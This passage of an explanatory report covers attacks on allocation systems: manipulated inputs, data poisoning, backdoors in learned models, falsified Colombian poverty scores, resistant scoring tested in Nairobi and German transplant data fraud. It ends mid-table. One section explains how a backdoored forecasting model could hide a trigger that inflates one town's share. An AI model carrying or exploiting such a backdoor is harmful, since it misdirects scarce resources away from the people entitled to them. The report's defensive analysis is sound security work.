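# Security threats to AI systems that allocate resources for large populations

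## How an allocation system works and where it can be attacked

An allocation system is software that uses a score, a forecast or an optimisation to divide a limited resource among many people or places. Governments use such systems to choose which households receive cash transfers, transplant services to rank patients waiting for an organ, grid operators to decide which power plants run, and cities to time traffic signals. Some consist of a few lines of arithmetic that a committee agreed on years ago, while others contain models that engineers have fitted to large sets of past records. Because the resource is limited, when one household, patient or district gets more than the rules allow, someone else gets less and may never find out why.

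A security threat to an allocation system is a deliberate attempt to change who gets a resource or to stop it from arriving. Ordinary error and bias can do as much harm, but they are unintended. Many important attacks, such as lying on a benefits form, require no knowledge of artificial intelligence (AI). But power grid operators and public offices are now adopting models that learn from data, and these models introduce new weaknesses.

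### From data to delivery

Most allocation systems follow the same steps. They start with data that a person reports (the income on a benefits form) or an instrument measures (the flow through a meter). Software turns the data into a prediction or a score, such as the electricity a city will draw at six in the evening. The system uses this result to make a decision that aims to maximise or minimise a quantity its designers chose, called the objective, within limits such as a budget or the capacity of a power line. A payment or a piece of equipment then carries out the decision.

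*Control Room of the Future* (Choi, 2026) outlines how a control room manages an electricity grid. The control room collects data, evaluates the state of the grid and transfers power. To do this, it forecasts, schedules and finally dispatches, which means deciding which power plants run and how much each produces. Choi puts the human operator at the center of this process, as the "brain of the grid".

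In its general form, the task is to choose amounts x₁, x₂, …, xₙ for n recipients so as to

maximise b₁(x₁) + b₂(x₂) + … + bₙ(xₙ), subject to x₁ + x₂ + … + xₙ ≤ S,

where bᵢ(xᵢ) is the benefit that recipient i draws from the amount xᵢ, and S is the supply. No amount may be negative, and real systems add many further limits. The inequality ties the recipients together: once the whole supply is gone, an extra unit for one has to come from another. The benefits are harder to pin down. Nobody can read off a meter what a cash transfer does for a family, so designers use a proxy, a measurable quantity in place of the one that matters, such as housing quality in place of poverty.

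### A reservoir and three towns

A hypothetical reservoir shows how an attack works. It holds 100 units of water, which a fixed formula divides among three towns in proportion to the needs they report. Town A reports 50 units, Town B 40 and Town C 30. The total of 120 is more than the reservoir holds, so Town A receives 41.7 units, Town B 33.3 and Town C 25.

The rule is xᵢ = S × rᵢ / R, where rᵢ is a town's report and R is the sum of the reports. The general form yields the same split if each town's benefit is its reported need times the logarithm of the water it receives, bᵢ = rᵢ log xᵢ. Each additional unit is then worth less to a town than the one before, and the best split is the one where one more unit would be worth the same to every town. This happens when rᵢ / xᵢ is equal for all three towns. A town's report therefore determines how much weight the objective gives to water for that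 town.

If Town C instead reports 60 while its real need stays at 30, the reports add up to 150 and Town C receives 40 units, ten more than it needs. Town A drops to 33.3 units and Town B to 26.7, which doubles their combined shortfall from 15 to 30.

Even a small exaggeration gains Town C water. Near the honest figure, each extra unit it claims brings about 0.63 units, and at a claim of 60 this return has fallen to 0.4. An operator who compares reports with old meter readings would notice a need that doubled overnight but might miss a claim of 33, which would still bring the town 1.8 extra units. The other towns can also exaggerate. If all three double their true figures, the split returns to 41.7, 33.3 and 25, and the reports no longer measure actual need.

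Town C's report is a manipulated input, meaning false or altered data given to a working system to change its decision. An attacker could also change how the reservoir's water is allocated in three other ways.

Attackers can exploit the objective without false data. Suppose the operator stops trusting reports and divides the water by last year's metered consumption. Town C can leave its leaking mains unrepaired until its meter actually shows 60. Every number is accurate, but Town C still receives 40 units because the formula gives more water to towns that consume more and counts leaks as consumption.

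Data poisoning makes a model faulty by corrupting the data it learns from. If the operator switches to a model that forecasts need from past records, someone who lowers Town A's figures in the archive might reduce its forecast from 50 to 30. The three forecasts then add up to 100, so Towns B and C get everything they need and Town A gets 30 units instead of 41.7, even though no one has tampered with that day's readings.

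An attack on physical infrastructure doesn't change the calculation. The software correctly assigns 33.3 units to Town B, but an attacker jams the valve on the town's pipe or cuts the power to the building where the software runs.

Defences against one route of attack do not work well against others. Checking reports against meters would stop Town C's lie, but it would not fix the town's leaking mains or help Town B with its valve.

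### Formulas, optimisation programs and learned models

The reservoir runs on a fixed formula that a person chose and wrote down, and anyone with a calculator can check the result. An optimisation program, such as the one used for grid dispatch, searches for the allocation that does best on the objective within the limits. The limits interact, so when a power line is already full, a small false reading can change which plants run on either side of it. A learned model takes its rule from past examples. One system can combine all three. For instance, a learned forecast might feed an optimisation program, and a fixed formula might set the final price.

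An attacker can target the inputs, code and machinery of an allocation system that uses a fixed formula. If the system learns from data, an attacker can also target the training data, the training process and the finished model. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes the standard vocabulary for attacks on these parts. The current edition, *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), classifies attacks on predictive models by the stage at which they happen and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

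Attacks during training are forms of poisoning. Once the model is used on new data, the main threat to its decisions is evasion, the NIST term for altering an input to get the prediction the attacker wants. Town C's false report would count as evasion if a learned model processed it. An attacker may aim to break availability, so that others cannot use the system in time, to violate integrity, so that its predictions serve the attacker, or to compromise privacy by extracting facts about the training data or the model. Integrity matters most for an allocation, but a privacy attack can make an integrity attack easier, since an applicant who has worked out how answers affect a score knows which ones to change.

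Vassilev and colleagues list six capabilities an attacker may have. The attacker may control some of the training data, the model's parameters, the inputs at deployment, or the source code, including open-source libraries the developers borrowed. Another attacker may only be able to send queries and read the answers. The sixth, which they call the label limit, is a restriction under which the attacker can add training examples but cannot choose the "correct answers" attached to them.

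One attack in the taxonomy, the backdoor, needs control of both the training data and the later inputs. The attacker plants a fault in the model that stays hidden until a chosen pattern, the trigger, appears in the input. The reservoir's forecasting model might do well on every test and then overestimate Town C's need whenever a meter reading ends in certain digits. Ordinary testing would be unlikely to reveal the fault, because testers would have no reason to try those digits.

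It is also harder to show that a learned model is secure. Cryptographers can often prove that a method is secure under stated conditions. Vassilev and colleagues point out that no comparable proofs exist for the learning algorithms in wide use, and that developers adopt many defences because they appear to work. For the reservoir, one line of algebra gives the gain from any false report in advance, but the operator of a large neural network has no such formula.

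The NIST taxonomy covers poisoning and manipulated inputs well, but it covers the other two routes less well. It leaves attacks on the platforms that run a model to traditional cybersecurity. It also has no obvious category for the case of the leaking mains, where the data are true but the designers chose to reward the wrong thing.

In *Securing AI Systems*, Kiribuchi, Zenitani and Semitsu (2025) offer a simpler scheme from the Japan AI Safety Institute. They object that the NIST taxonomy lists the same attack under several headings (model poisoning has three codes), and they sort attacks into eleven types by technical method alone. Their list partly covers hardware, since it includes Rowhammer, an attack that changes stored values by disturbing a computer's memory chips.

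In their picture of a typical AI system, developers also retrain the model, continuously or at intervals, on data from its own operation. If nobody catches Town C's false 60, it goes into the archive, and next year's model learns that Town C needs 60. The manipulated input then becomes data poisoning without further effort by the attacker.

### Threat models and attackers

How realistic these dangers are depends on the attacker. A threat model is a statement of who the attacker is, what they want, what they know and what they can change. In the reservoir example, the attacker is a town that wants more water, knows the formula and can change one of the three numbers. If the town also had access to the archive, a defence designed for the first threat model might fail completely.

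Vassilev and colleagues distinguish attacks by how much the attacker knows about the system. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows everything. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing and can at most send queries. Gray-box attacks lie between the two. Researchers study white-box attacks mainly to see how a system holds up against the strongest possible attacker, but white-box knowledge can be common among people applying to public allocation systems. A government that publishes its scoring formula, as fairness to applicants would suggest, gives every applicant that knowledge.

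Applicants are the most numerous attackers and individually the weakest. Each wants only a larger share and can change only their own data, but a trick that works for one household can spread through a neighbourhood. Officials can do more as insiders, meaning attackers who misuse access that their job gives them. They may be able to edit other people's records or adjust the weights in a formula, and they often know which checks exist.

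Market participants routinely supply inputs to the system. For example, companies that sell electricity to a grid operator submit bids at the operator's request. Participants can pay specialists to study the rules, and their best opportunities to exploit them may involve no false statements. Criminals want money and may not care how the system divides the resource, because they can extort money by threatening to stop it.

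States may want disruption for its own sake and can prepare for years. Lee (2026), in *Critical infrastructure is racing to adopt AI. Why visibility must come first*, warns that state-backed attackers are already mapping physical control loops, the cycles of measurement and adjustment that keep industrial equipment running. Lee heads Dragos, which sells security for such equipment, and so has a commercial interest in the warning. Mapping is also only reconnaissance, and attackers would still have to do more to attack an allocation successfully.

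AI has made break-ins easier to prepare. Anthropic's model Claude Mythos Preview has found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, while models a year earlier were finding fewer than 100. ARI (2026), an advocacy group that wants more public spending on AI security, describes hospitals and utilities racing to patch such flaws while attackers could be exploiting them. Easier break-ins help criminals and states, who have to get into a system first, but make little difference to applicants, who only have to fill in a form.

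An attacker's gain can also differ widely from the victims' loss. Town C gains 15 units of water by lying, while someone who shuts all three valves gains no water but deprives the towns of 100 units. The target value (what the attacker gets from the attack) and the severity (the harm done) therefore need separate estimates.

### Where AI already takes part

The electricity grid offers the clearest view of current use. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT) manages about 90 per cent of the state's electric load, serving more than 27 million customers with some 1,250 generating units. ERCOT's *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025) lists two kinds of machine learning already in use. One forecasts the charge left in batteries and the demand of large customers that can adjust their use. The other detects anomalies in market prices. ERCOT lists better dispatch as a future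 possibility and describes decision support as recommendations to human operators. The machine learning models therefore either produce forecasts early in the allocation process or run alongside it as a check.

Grid operators are also starting to use language models for peripheral tasks in the same control rooms. *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management* (Abdul-Rahman and Gopinathan) describes a pilot at California's grid operator that uses one to help process requests for planned maintenance. EPRI (2026), the US electricity industry's research institute, offers a tool that ranks and summarises alarms and answers operators' questions in plain English. Neither tool decides who gets power, but both influence what the operator notices, and an attacker who could push an alarm down the list would gain time. ERCOT lists cybersecurity risks and the models' poor grasp of physical principles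 among the reasons to keep language models in a supporting role under expert oversight.

The consultancy Verdantix's *Market Insight* similarly reports that, across utilities, AI adoption is speeding up in forecasting and planning, while autonomous real-time control remains limited. Regulators have only begun to collect the details. On 17 September 2026, New York's Public Service Commission addressed AI use at the state's gas, water and electric utilities. The utilities will have to report on it twice a year, according to The News International's *New York now requires utilities to report their AI use* (2026). King (2026), in *New York to begin monitoring utilities' use of AI*, names facility inspections, outage modelling and customer service as typical uses. Of these, outage modelling is closest to allocation, since a utility can use it to decide where to send a limited number of repair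 crews. Walton (2026), in *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’*, reports that the regulators believe the systems create new risks for critical infrastructure.

For benefits and health care, the recent evidence is more indirect. The US government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 directed federal agencies to use AI in their daily operations. The American Security Project's *Securing U.S. AI Infrastructure* (2026) reports that more than 90 per cent of federal workers use AI or plan to, but that figure covers all office work and does not measure automated eligibility decisions. Government Technology reported that New York's state comptroller audited four agencies, including the Office for the Aging, and found central oversight of their AI "inadequate". The audit covered 2019 to 2024 and examined governance, not the award of benefits.

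HSToday's *AI in Critical Infrastructure* describes emergency communication centres that rely on AI to help classify incoming reports. This comes close to allocation, because the classification can affect who gets an ambulance first. These sources don't make clear how many benefit or treatment decisions now depend on a learned model, or how often a person overrules the model.

Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026) take the most worried view in *Load-Bearing*, written for the Carnegie Endowment in December. They argue that AI is becoming essential to managing the US energy grid, to safe transport and to communications, and that adoption is moving faster than the means of containing the risks. They compare the present with the 1990s, when utilities began connecting their systems to the internet, and note that utilities have struggled with cyber threats ever since. A failed model at a bank might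 cause a needless fraud alert, they write, whereas a failed control system at a utility could leave homes without power or water. These failures are hypothetical, and the argument rests mainly on the analogy with the 1990s.

AI needs data centres, power, water and telecommunications, and the operators of those services increasingly need AI. If the reservoir's forecasting model ran in a data centre cooled with water from the same reservoir, a jammed valve could disable the forecast as well as the supply. Pendleton and colleagues add that a handful of companies account for much of the investment. They first raised this concern about cloud computing in 2024, and several large outages have since shown that it was justified.

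They expect AI to gradually displace human labour, leaving people fewer chances to step in or reverse course. This is compatible with the Texas account, in which software advises and operators decide, because an operator can depend on a forecast long before anyone allows the software to act alone. An experienced operator would probably reject a forecast that Town A needs no water at all. But a forecast of 30 units when the town needs 50 would look ordinary, and the operator would need an independent record of the town's demand to notice the error.

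## Falsified poverty scores in Colombia and a test of resistant scoring in Kenya

Governments often have no reliable record of what poor households earn, so many use a proxy means test, which estimates poverty from things an interviewer can see or ask about, such as the state of the house or years of schooling. In the 1990s, Colombia introduced one called Sisbén, a Spanish acronym for System of Beneficiary Selection. Between 1994 and 2003, municipal staff went door to door in poorer neighbourhoods with a questionnaire, and a computer program turned each family's answers into a score from 0 (poorest) to 100.

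Sisbén was a fixed formula that added up points for utilities, housing, education and demographics (which included income). An urban family with a score of 47 or less could get subsidised public health insurance, so one point could decide whether it was covered. After 2002, other programmes also used the score, including housing improvement, food for the elderly and educational subsidies.

The national government wrote the questionnaire and the scoring program, but each municipality decided when to hold interviews and processed the answers itself. A local official with access to the files could therefore change the answers of thousands of households.

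### The jump at 47

Camacho and Conover (2010), in *Manipulation of Social Program Eligibility*, analysed the Sisbén records of about 18 million urban residents, roughly 40 per cent of Colombia's population. The cheating was real, but they inferred it from statistical patterns years later.

In the early years, the number of interviews rose sharply around mayoral elections, most clearly before the 1997 election. Many Colombians believed that being interviewed was enough to qualify, so a mayor could win goodwill just by sending out interviewers. Camacho and Conover call this strategic but not necessarily corrupt, since a mayor could do it without falsifying any scores.

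Some time after July 1997, the national planning agency explained the formula to municipal administrators in a presentation and a pamphlet. From 1998 on, many more families scored just below 47 than just above it, and the gap widened until 2003. The election-time surges in interviews disappeared. Camacho and Conover explain the switch from extra interviews to lower scores with a simple model in which a politician can win votes by doing either. The pamphlet made lowering scores much easier.

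The innocent causes checked in the study might have lowered scores in general, but they would not have produced a jump exactly at the eligibility line just after officials learned the formula. The questionnaire allows about 16 billion combinations of answers, but these do not cluster below 47. A recession in 1999 probably made more families poor, yet there was no jump when the formula was applied to national household surveys from 1993, 1997 and 2003, whose respondents had much less reason to lie. Municipalities had not moved on to poorer neighbourhoods over time either.

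### Officials or households

The jump alone doesn't show who cheated, since a household can lie, an interviewer can sell favourable answers, and an official can edit the file afterwards. Camacho and Conover recalculated the scores from the recorded answers. Most matched, so the cheats had usually falsified the answers and rarely typed a new total over the true one. The cheating was cruder in eight municipalities, where thousands of families had a total score of zero, which real answers would almost never produce.

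About 415,000 people were in families whose answers were nearly identical to those of another family in the same municipality and month. Of these people, 97 per cent scored below 47, compared with about half of the respondents in the 1993 national survey, and 91 per cent were interviewed after 1997. One municipality recorded interviews with some 45,000 people on a single day, all with a score of 31. Their records listed the same schooling, earnings and possessions, and the same supervisor, coordinator and data-entry person. They lived in different neighbourhoods, so they were very unlikely to have copied from one another, and the pattern would have been hard for a supervisor to miss.

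The timing of elections provides further evidence against officials. In the six months before a mayoral election, the jump at 47 was larger in municipalities where the previous race had been close. A one standard deviation increase in closeness was associated with a 0.18 standard deviation increase in the jump. This relationship disappeared outside the election season. Households want health insurance all year round, so the pattern is better explained by politicians' incentives than by households'. The jump was also slightly smaller in places with more community organisations or higher newspaper circulation, though the paper describes this evidence as only suggestive.

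Camacho and Conover roughly estimate that three million people had their scores changed between 1994 and 2003. That is equal to a third of the number who should have qualified, and it cost about 7 per cent of the health and social security budget. The copied answers account for only about a seventh of the three million, so it is less certain who falsified the rest. Camacho and Conover do not rule out cheating by households, and they mention stories of people hiding belongings and borrowing children for the interview.

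The harm is also hard to judge. People at the threshold lived on the equivalent of about $49 a month each, so many of those who gained were probably poor. But if they gained through political connections, the money was no longer going to the people who needed it most.

In Georgia, the evidence suggests that the manipulation came from households. McConnell and Millán-Quijano (2024), in *Welfare Eligibility Manipulation*, studied a national cash programme that also uses a fixed proxy means test. Benefits fall in steps as the score rises, with the largest drop at 65,000, and a household can ask for a new assessment a year after its first. First scores were distributed smoothly around 65,000, but final scores bunched just below it. About 10 per cent of households just under the threshold asked for a reassessment, compared with about 30 per cent of those just over. The rate of reassessments started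 by the agency did not jump at the threshold.

Households that had asked for a second visit were much less likely to have livestock when it took place. Their land and the quality of their houses did not change. Some families surely had honest reasons to ask, and McConnell and Millán-Quijano cannot tell whether a family sold its livestock or hid it. They estimate that the cost to the state was at least an additional 25 per cent of its initial spending on the households they studied.

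### Why cheap traits make bad measures

A household can hide a cow from an inspector more easily than a house, because it can move the cow off the farm before the inspector arrives. Computer scientists study this kind of manipulation as strategic classification. Once people know which traits a rule rewards, they change or misreport those traits, and the rule becomes less accurate. Economists know a broader version as Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

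Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, propose a scoring rule that allows for this response in advance. The rule is a weighted sum:

payment = α + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …,

where xₖ is the level of trait k that the agency observes, βₖ is the weight on it and α is a constant. Let zₖ be the level a person would show if nothing depended on it. Moving away from that level costs the person ½cₖ(xₖ − zₖ)², where cₖ is large for traits that are hard to manipulate. The squared term means that the first small change is almost free and each further one costs more.

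An extra unit of the trait brings the person βₖ in payment and costs cₖ(xₖ − zₖ). The person keeps going until the two are equal, which happens at

xₖ = zₖ + βₖ/cₖ.

People therefore shift a trait further when it has a large weight or is easy to manipulate. Ordinary machine learning chooses the weights that work best on the natural levels zₖ, as if nobody would react, while the resistant method chooses those that work best on the shifted levels. In the full model, manipulating one trait can also make it easier to manipulate another.

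Gaming makes payments less accurate because people differ in how much they do it. Some have more time or skill, or fewer scruples, so a high score can reflect either real need or more gaming. If everyone shifted a trait by the same amount, the agency could subtract the shift from every payment and lose no accuracy. A trait's weight βₖ determines both how far people shift the trait and how much each unit of the shift adds to their payment, so the undeserved gain from one trait is βₖ²/cₖ. Halving the weight cuts that gain to a quarter.

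A hypothetical agency scores households on missing appliances and on poor housing. The two scores are independent, and each has a standard deviation of one point. The right payment rises by $3 for each appliance point and by $2 for each housing point. Hiding a television (c₁ = 1) is much easier than making a house look worse (c₂ = 8). Half the households manipulate their scores as the model predicts, and the other half never do.

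With the accurate weights of 3 and 2, a manipulating household adds 3 points to its appliance score and a quarter of a point to its housing score. This raises its payment by 3 × 3 + 2 × 0.25 = $9.50. The agency can take $4.75 off every payment to get the average right, but then the half of households that manipulate get $4.75 too much and the other half get $4.75 too little.

For any weights β₁ and β₂, with the constant set in the same way, the average squared error is

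(3 − β₁)² + (2 − β₂)² + (g/2)², where g = β₁² + β₂²/8.

The first two terms measure the loss from weighting real differences too lightly, and the last measures the loss from manipulation. The sum is smallest when the weights are about 1.39 and 1.75.

| Rule | Weight on appliances | Weight on housing | Undeserved gain | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.00 | 2.00 | $9.50 | $4.75 |
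| Appliances left out | 0 | 2.00 | $0.50 | $3.01 |
| Resistant | 1.39 | 1.75 | $2.32 | $2.00 |

The resistant rule cuts the weight on appliances by more than half and barely changes the weight on housing. It also does better than leaving appliances out, because not owning a television is still some evidence of poverty. If nobody cheated, however, the resistant rule would still be off by about $2, while the ordinary rule (without its $4.75 deduction) would be exactly right.

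Another common response is to keep the ordinary method and retrain it whenever people learn to game it. In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, the revised version of the paper, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2025) simulate how this can fail. An ordinary rule had an average squared error of 0.25 on its training data and 4,198 once simulated people responded to it. Retraining moved the weight to other traits, which people then manipulated. After a thousand rounds, the rule was still swinging between bad solutions, whereas the resistant rule had an error of about 7. These settings were chosen to show a case where manipulation does great damage, and in other settings retraining can settle down.

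Under the model, a trait that is easy to manipulate may deserve more weight if the people who manipulate most are the ones the programme wants to reach, because manipulation is then a sign of need. This could matter in Georgia, where McConnell and Millán-Quijano found that the households that responded to the threshold were somewhat poorer than the rest of their sample.

### The experiment in Nairobi

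Björkegren and his co-authors tested their method in 2019 and early 2020 on 1,557 smartphone owners in Nairobi. Loan apps were common in Kenya, where 27 per cent of adults had a digital loan outstanding. These apps use a learned model to turn phone habits into a credit score. Financial regulations kept the researchers from making loans, so they built an app that recorded phone use in a similar way and paid small rewards.

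The app tracked more than 1,000 indicators, including calls, texts, battery level and location. In some weeks participants received a flat payment, so the researchers could observe their normal habits. In other weeks the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, for instance 12 Kenyan shillings (about 12 US cents) for each incoming call, up to a limit. Björkegren and colleagues used the responses to estimate how hard it was for people to change each habit.

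Texts were by far the easiest to manipulate. By the model's estimates, a one-cent reward for each would lead people to send about 29 more texts a week, but the same reward for calls would add only two outgoing calls and about one incoming call. Manipulation was also twice as easy for people at the 90th percentile of skill as for those at the 10th.

In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings, about $10, to participants whose phone use led it to classify them as having a certain characteristic, such as a high income. The researchers randomly assigned each person an ordinary or a resistant rule. They told some participants only which characteristic the app was predicting, and showed others the full formula and a calculator for trying out different habits.

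High earners tended to make more calls and send fewer texts, so the ordinary rule for income added 0.63 cents for each outgoing call and subtracted 0.40 cents for each outgoing text. The resistant rule added 0.54 cents for each outgoing call but subtracted only 0.11 cents for each outgoing text. It also dropped incoming texts and added a small penalty for evening texts, which were harder to manipulate.

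Participants who had not seen the formula guessed poorly which behaviour it rewarded. When asked to act like high earners, they made slightly fewer calls and sent more texts, although these changes could be due to chance. Those who had seen the formula made about 14 more calls and sent about 17 fewer texts a week, again with wide margins of error. Across all the characteristics, 75 per cent of the estimated changes went in the rewarded direction when the researchers disclosed the formula, compared with 39 per cent when they did not.

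Error was the gap between what each person received and what that person's real characteristics called for. With secret rules, the typical error was $3.78 for the ordinary method and $3.71 for the resistant one, a difference that could be due to chance. With disclosed rules, the errors were $4.64 and $4.13, so the resistant method's error was 11 per cent lower. Disclosure raised the ordinary method's error by 23 per cent. If an agency disclosed its rule and switched to the resistant method at the same time, its error would rise by only 9.3 per cent.

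This is good evidence that the method works against real people, but the advantage is modest. For income alone, the difference between the two disclosed rules could easily have been due to chance. Phone habits explained only about 3 per cent of the variation in income, and the typical error was about as large as the average payment, so neither rule would be a good way to find the poor. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2026) report in the online appendix to *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* that they chose characteristics partly because the two methods gave clearly different rules for them. This may have favoured rules that are sensitive to manipulation. But they had also discussed with participants how to change various habits, which made the attack stronger than most applicants could manage at first.

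Most of the data in this attack were true. Checking the phone records for false entries would have found nothing, because a participant's 14 extra calls were real, as was the metered water use in the town with the leaking mains.

### Phone data and cash aid in Togo

Togo used a learned model of this kind to hand out aid. In April 2020 the government launched Novissi, a cash programme run entirely over mobile phones, to help informal workers who had lost income in the pandemic. It had reached 819,972 people by March 2021 (Debenedetti, 2021, *Togo's Novissi Cash Transfer*).

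The program began using the learned model when it expanded to rural areas. The government first used satellite images to find the poorest districts, according to *Can Strategic Data Collection Improve the Performance of Poverty Prediction Models?* (2022). A model that researchers had trained on survey answers and phone records then identified the poorest phone subscribers there. *Phone Sharing and Cash Transfers in Togo* (2021) reports that applicants registered through a short text-based survey and gave their voter ID number. Those who qualified received monthly payments for five months, starting immediately.

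The phone model was better than the alternatives but far from precise. One measure of accuracy is the chance that a method ranks a randomly chosen poor person as poorer than a randomly chosen better-off one. Guessing would score 0.50. *Poverty Mapping* (2026), a review of the field, puts the phone model at 0.70. Choosing people by prefecture, a large administrative area, scored 0.64, and choosing by the smaller canton scored 0.59.

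There appears to be no documented case of people changing their phone use to qualify for Novissi. This is only weak evidence that the model was secure, since a person who made fewer calls to look poor would leave much the same record as someone who really was poor. But the programme's design probably made manipulation harder. Payments started as soon as people registered, so applicants had little time to adjust their habits after hearing about the programme. The voter ID requirement also made it harder for one person to register many SIM cards.

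A permanent programme would give people more time to learn how to manipulate it. *Machine learning and phone data can improve targeting of humanitarian aid*, an evaluation of the Togo model, suggests that future systems could use recent phone data to find people whose consumption has suddenly fallen after a crisis. Such a system would be more responsive, but it might reward anyone who stopped making calls for a few weeks.

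Togo's later nationwide cash transfer scheme returned to more familiar methods. The national statistics institute and a development agency identified 700,000 vulnerable households from monetary and non-monetary indicators of poverty, according to Togo First's *Togo Begins Nationwide Cash Transfer Scheme for 700,000 Vulnerable Households*.

Togolese authorities have documented an attack that targets aid recipients. In October 2025, the national computer emergency response team, CERT.tg (2025), warned of a fake website that promised visitors up to 45,500 CFA francs. The site asked them to take a quiz and share the link, and its operators aimed to collect personal details and mobile money accounts. No scoring rule can prevent this kind of fraud, because it can take the money after it arrives without changing who qualifies for aid.

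### Secrecy and the right to know

Colombia responded to the falsified scores by writing a new questionnaire and keeping the new formula secret for the second version of Sisbén, which started in 2003. The government also restricted interviews before elections in certain municipalities. Because it made these changes together, the effect of the secrecy is hard to isolate. Secrecy did not stop all cheating. Camacho and Conover cite a 2008 study by Bottia, Cardona and Medina that documents manipulation by individuals under the second version.

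Keeping a scoring rule secret works only if people can't guess what it rewards. With a household survey they usually can, because owning less obviously makes a household look poorer. Björkegren and colleagues describe a study in Indonesia in which officials added a question about flat-screen televisions to a census. On a later survey, people underreported owning one by 16 per cent.

How phone habits are scored is harder to guess, as the wrong guesses in Nairobi suggest. *Program Targeting with Machine Learning and Mobile Phone Data* (2022), a study of aid to very poor households in Afghanistan, notes that a complex model may obscure the logic of its decisions, leaving less room for manipulation. But an attacker can still learn part of a secret rule by experimenting. Björkegren and colleagues recount a 2015 news report of a fraudster who used 30 SIM cards to generate data and spent months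 studying which loan applications a digital lender approved. He worked out enough of the rule to take $30,000 in one day.

Applicants also have a claim to know how an agency judges them. The European Union's data protection law entitles people to "meaningful information about the logic" of automated decisions. This information is useful in practice because scores contain errors. When Camacho and Conover recalculated the Sisbén scores, the income part did not match for some families in 720 municipalities, perhaps because staff had entered the wrong minimum wage. To find such a mistake, a family would have needed the formula and its own recorded answers.

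Kenya now faces this problem on a national scale. Lighthouse Reports' *How Kenya Used a Predictive Algorithm to Transfer Health Costs* (2026) describes how the country's Social Health Authority asks households dozens of questions about how they live and what they own. A learned model predicts their income from the answers, and the authority charges them a percentage of that estimate for health insurance. The investigation is about poor people being overcharged, but the system also gives every household a reason to hide what it owns. People who want to contest a bill need to know which answers raised it, but disclosing this would also show other households what to leave out.

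The Nairobi experiment suggests that this conflict is smaller than it looks. The 23 per cent loss for an ordinary model partly supports technology companies' frequent argument that disclosure would ruin their models, but a resistant rule avoids most of that loss. Björkegren and colleagues' model predicted that disclosing the resistant rule would reduce accuracy by 9.8 per cent, close to the 9.3 per cent they then measured. A regulator could ask an agency for such an estimate before deciding whether the agency's formula may stay secret.

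These figures are only a rough guide for benefits like Colombia's, because payments in Nairobi rose gradually with the score, whereas a Colombian family gained the full benefit at a cut-off of 47. A sharp cut-off gives people near it a much stronger reason to cheat. In Georgia, requests for reassessment jumped only at the largest step in benefits. Replacing one large step with several small ones might therefore reduce cheating even if the formula is public.

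The resistant rule also assumes that applicants do the manipulating and that some traits are harder for them to change than others. An official entering the data can record a brick wall as mud as easily as delete a television, so giving less weight to easily changed traits offers little protection. Two outside researchers exposed the officials in Colombia because they had the formula, the answers and the scores, and could search them for families with suspiciously similar records. A government could run the same search every month and send someone to check a few of the homes it flags.

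## Falsified patient data in liver allocation

German transplant doctors had the same kind of access to their allocation system as Colombia's municipal officials had to theirs. They reported the medical data that determined their own patients' positions on the liver waiting list, and for years nobody outside the hospital routinely checked those reports against the patients' files. In the scandal that became public in 2012, insiders had entered false data into a fixed formula.

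### How the MELD score ranks patients

Eurotransplant, a foundation in Leiden, the Netherlands, allocates organs from dead donors in eight European countries, including Germany. For each donated liver, it lists suitable patients, starting with those in immediate danger of death and those who need more than one organ. It ranks the rest by their score on the Model for End-Stage Liver Disease (MELD), which estimates a patient's risk of dying within three months. *Experience Since MELD Implementation* (Quante, Benckert and colleagues, 2012) reports that Germany and most of its Eurotransplant partners adopted MELD in December 2006 because more and more people were dying on the waiting list.

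The classic formula uses three blood values:

MELD = 3.78 ln(bilirubin) + 11.2 ln(INR) + 9.57 ln(creatinine) + 6.43

Bilirubin is a waste product that builds up when the liver fails, and the INR measures how slowly the blood clots. Creatinine is a waste product that healthy kidneys remove. Values below 1 count as 1, so the lowest possible score is 6. The highest is 40. Statisticians estimated the weights from the survival of past patients, but a hospital only applies the resulting formula. Germany's Federal Court of Justice, the BGH (2017), put the three-month risk of death at 1 per cent for a score of 6 and 98 per cent for a score of 40.

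Dialysis removes creatinine from the blood, which makes failing kidneys look healthier on a test. The formula therefore uses a creatinine value of 4.0 milligrams per decilitre, the highest it allows, for anyone who had dialysis at least twice in the previous week. According to *Experiences from six years of quality assured Model of End Stage Liver Disease (MELD) diagnostics*, 24 hours of continuous dialysis also counts.

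Because of this correction, a false dialysis entry adds 9.57 × ln 4, or about 13 points, to the score of a patient whose true creatinine is 1.0. *Regelverstöße in der Transplantationsmedizin* (Otto, 2013), a set of slides on rule-breaking in transplant medicine, gives the example of a patient with a bilirubin of 8.5, an INR of 1.8 and a creatinine of 1.2. This patient's score is 23 without dialysis and 34 with it. To gain as much from bilirubin alone, a doctor would have to report a level 21 times as high, which no one would believe.

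Patients in the middle of the list had the most to gain from falsified data. An extra 13 points would still leave someone with a true score of 10 far from the top, and someone with a score of 38 was already there.

### The hospitals and the audits

The investigation began with an anonymous tip about the university hospital in Göttingen (Verrel, *Manipulationen in der Transplantationsmedizin*, 2020). Germany had had an audit commission for organ allocation since 2001 (Prüfungskommission, *Dokumentation der Prüfung von Allokationsauffälligkeiten*, 2012), but it had examined individual cases only after someone raised a suspicion.

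The surgeon at the centre of the case had faced similar allegations before. The broadcaster DW reports that he is said to have falsified data on more than 20 patients in Regensburg between 2004 and 2006. Prosecutors decided that this was at most an administrative offence, and in 2008 he moved to Göttingen. Almost all of the Regensburg period came before Germany adopted MELD, so the older system, which relied more on clinical judgement, was apparently vulnerable to false data too.

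After the Göttingen case became public, auditors visited all 24 German hospitals with a liver transplant programme. Deutscher Bundestag's *Überprüfung der Transplantationszentren in Deutschland durch die Prüfungskommission* (2014), a government reply to members of parliament, describes their method. Eurotransplant supplied data that flagged suspicious reports, such as dialysis in a patient with normal creatinine or a change in blood values that had moved the score by more than five points. The auditors then looked for the treatment record or bill for each reported dialysis and, if the dialysis had taken place, checked whether the patient had needed it.

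Otto's slides list the results by hospital for transplants between 2007 and 2012:

| Hospital | Patient files checked | Files with rule violations |
|---|---|---|
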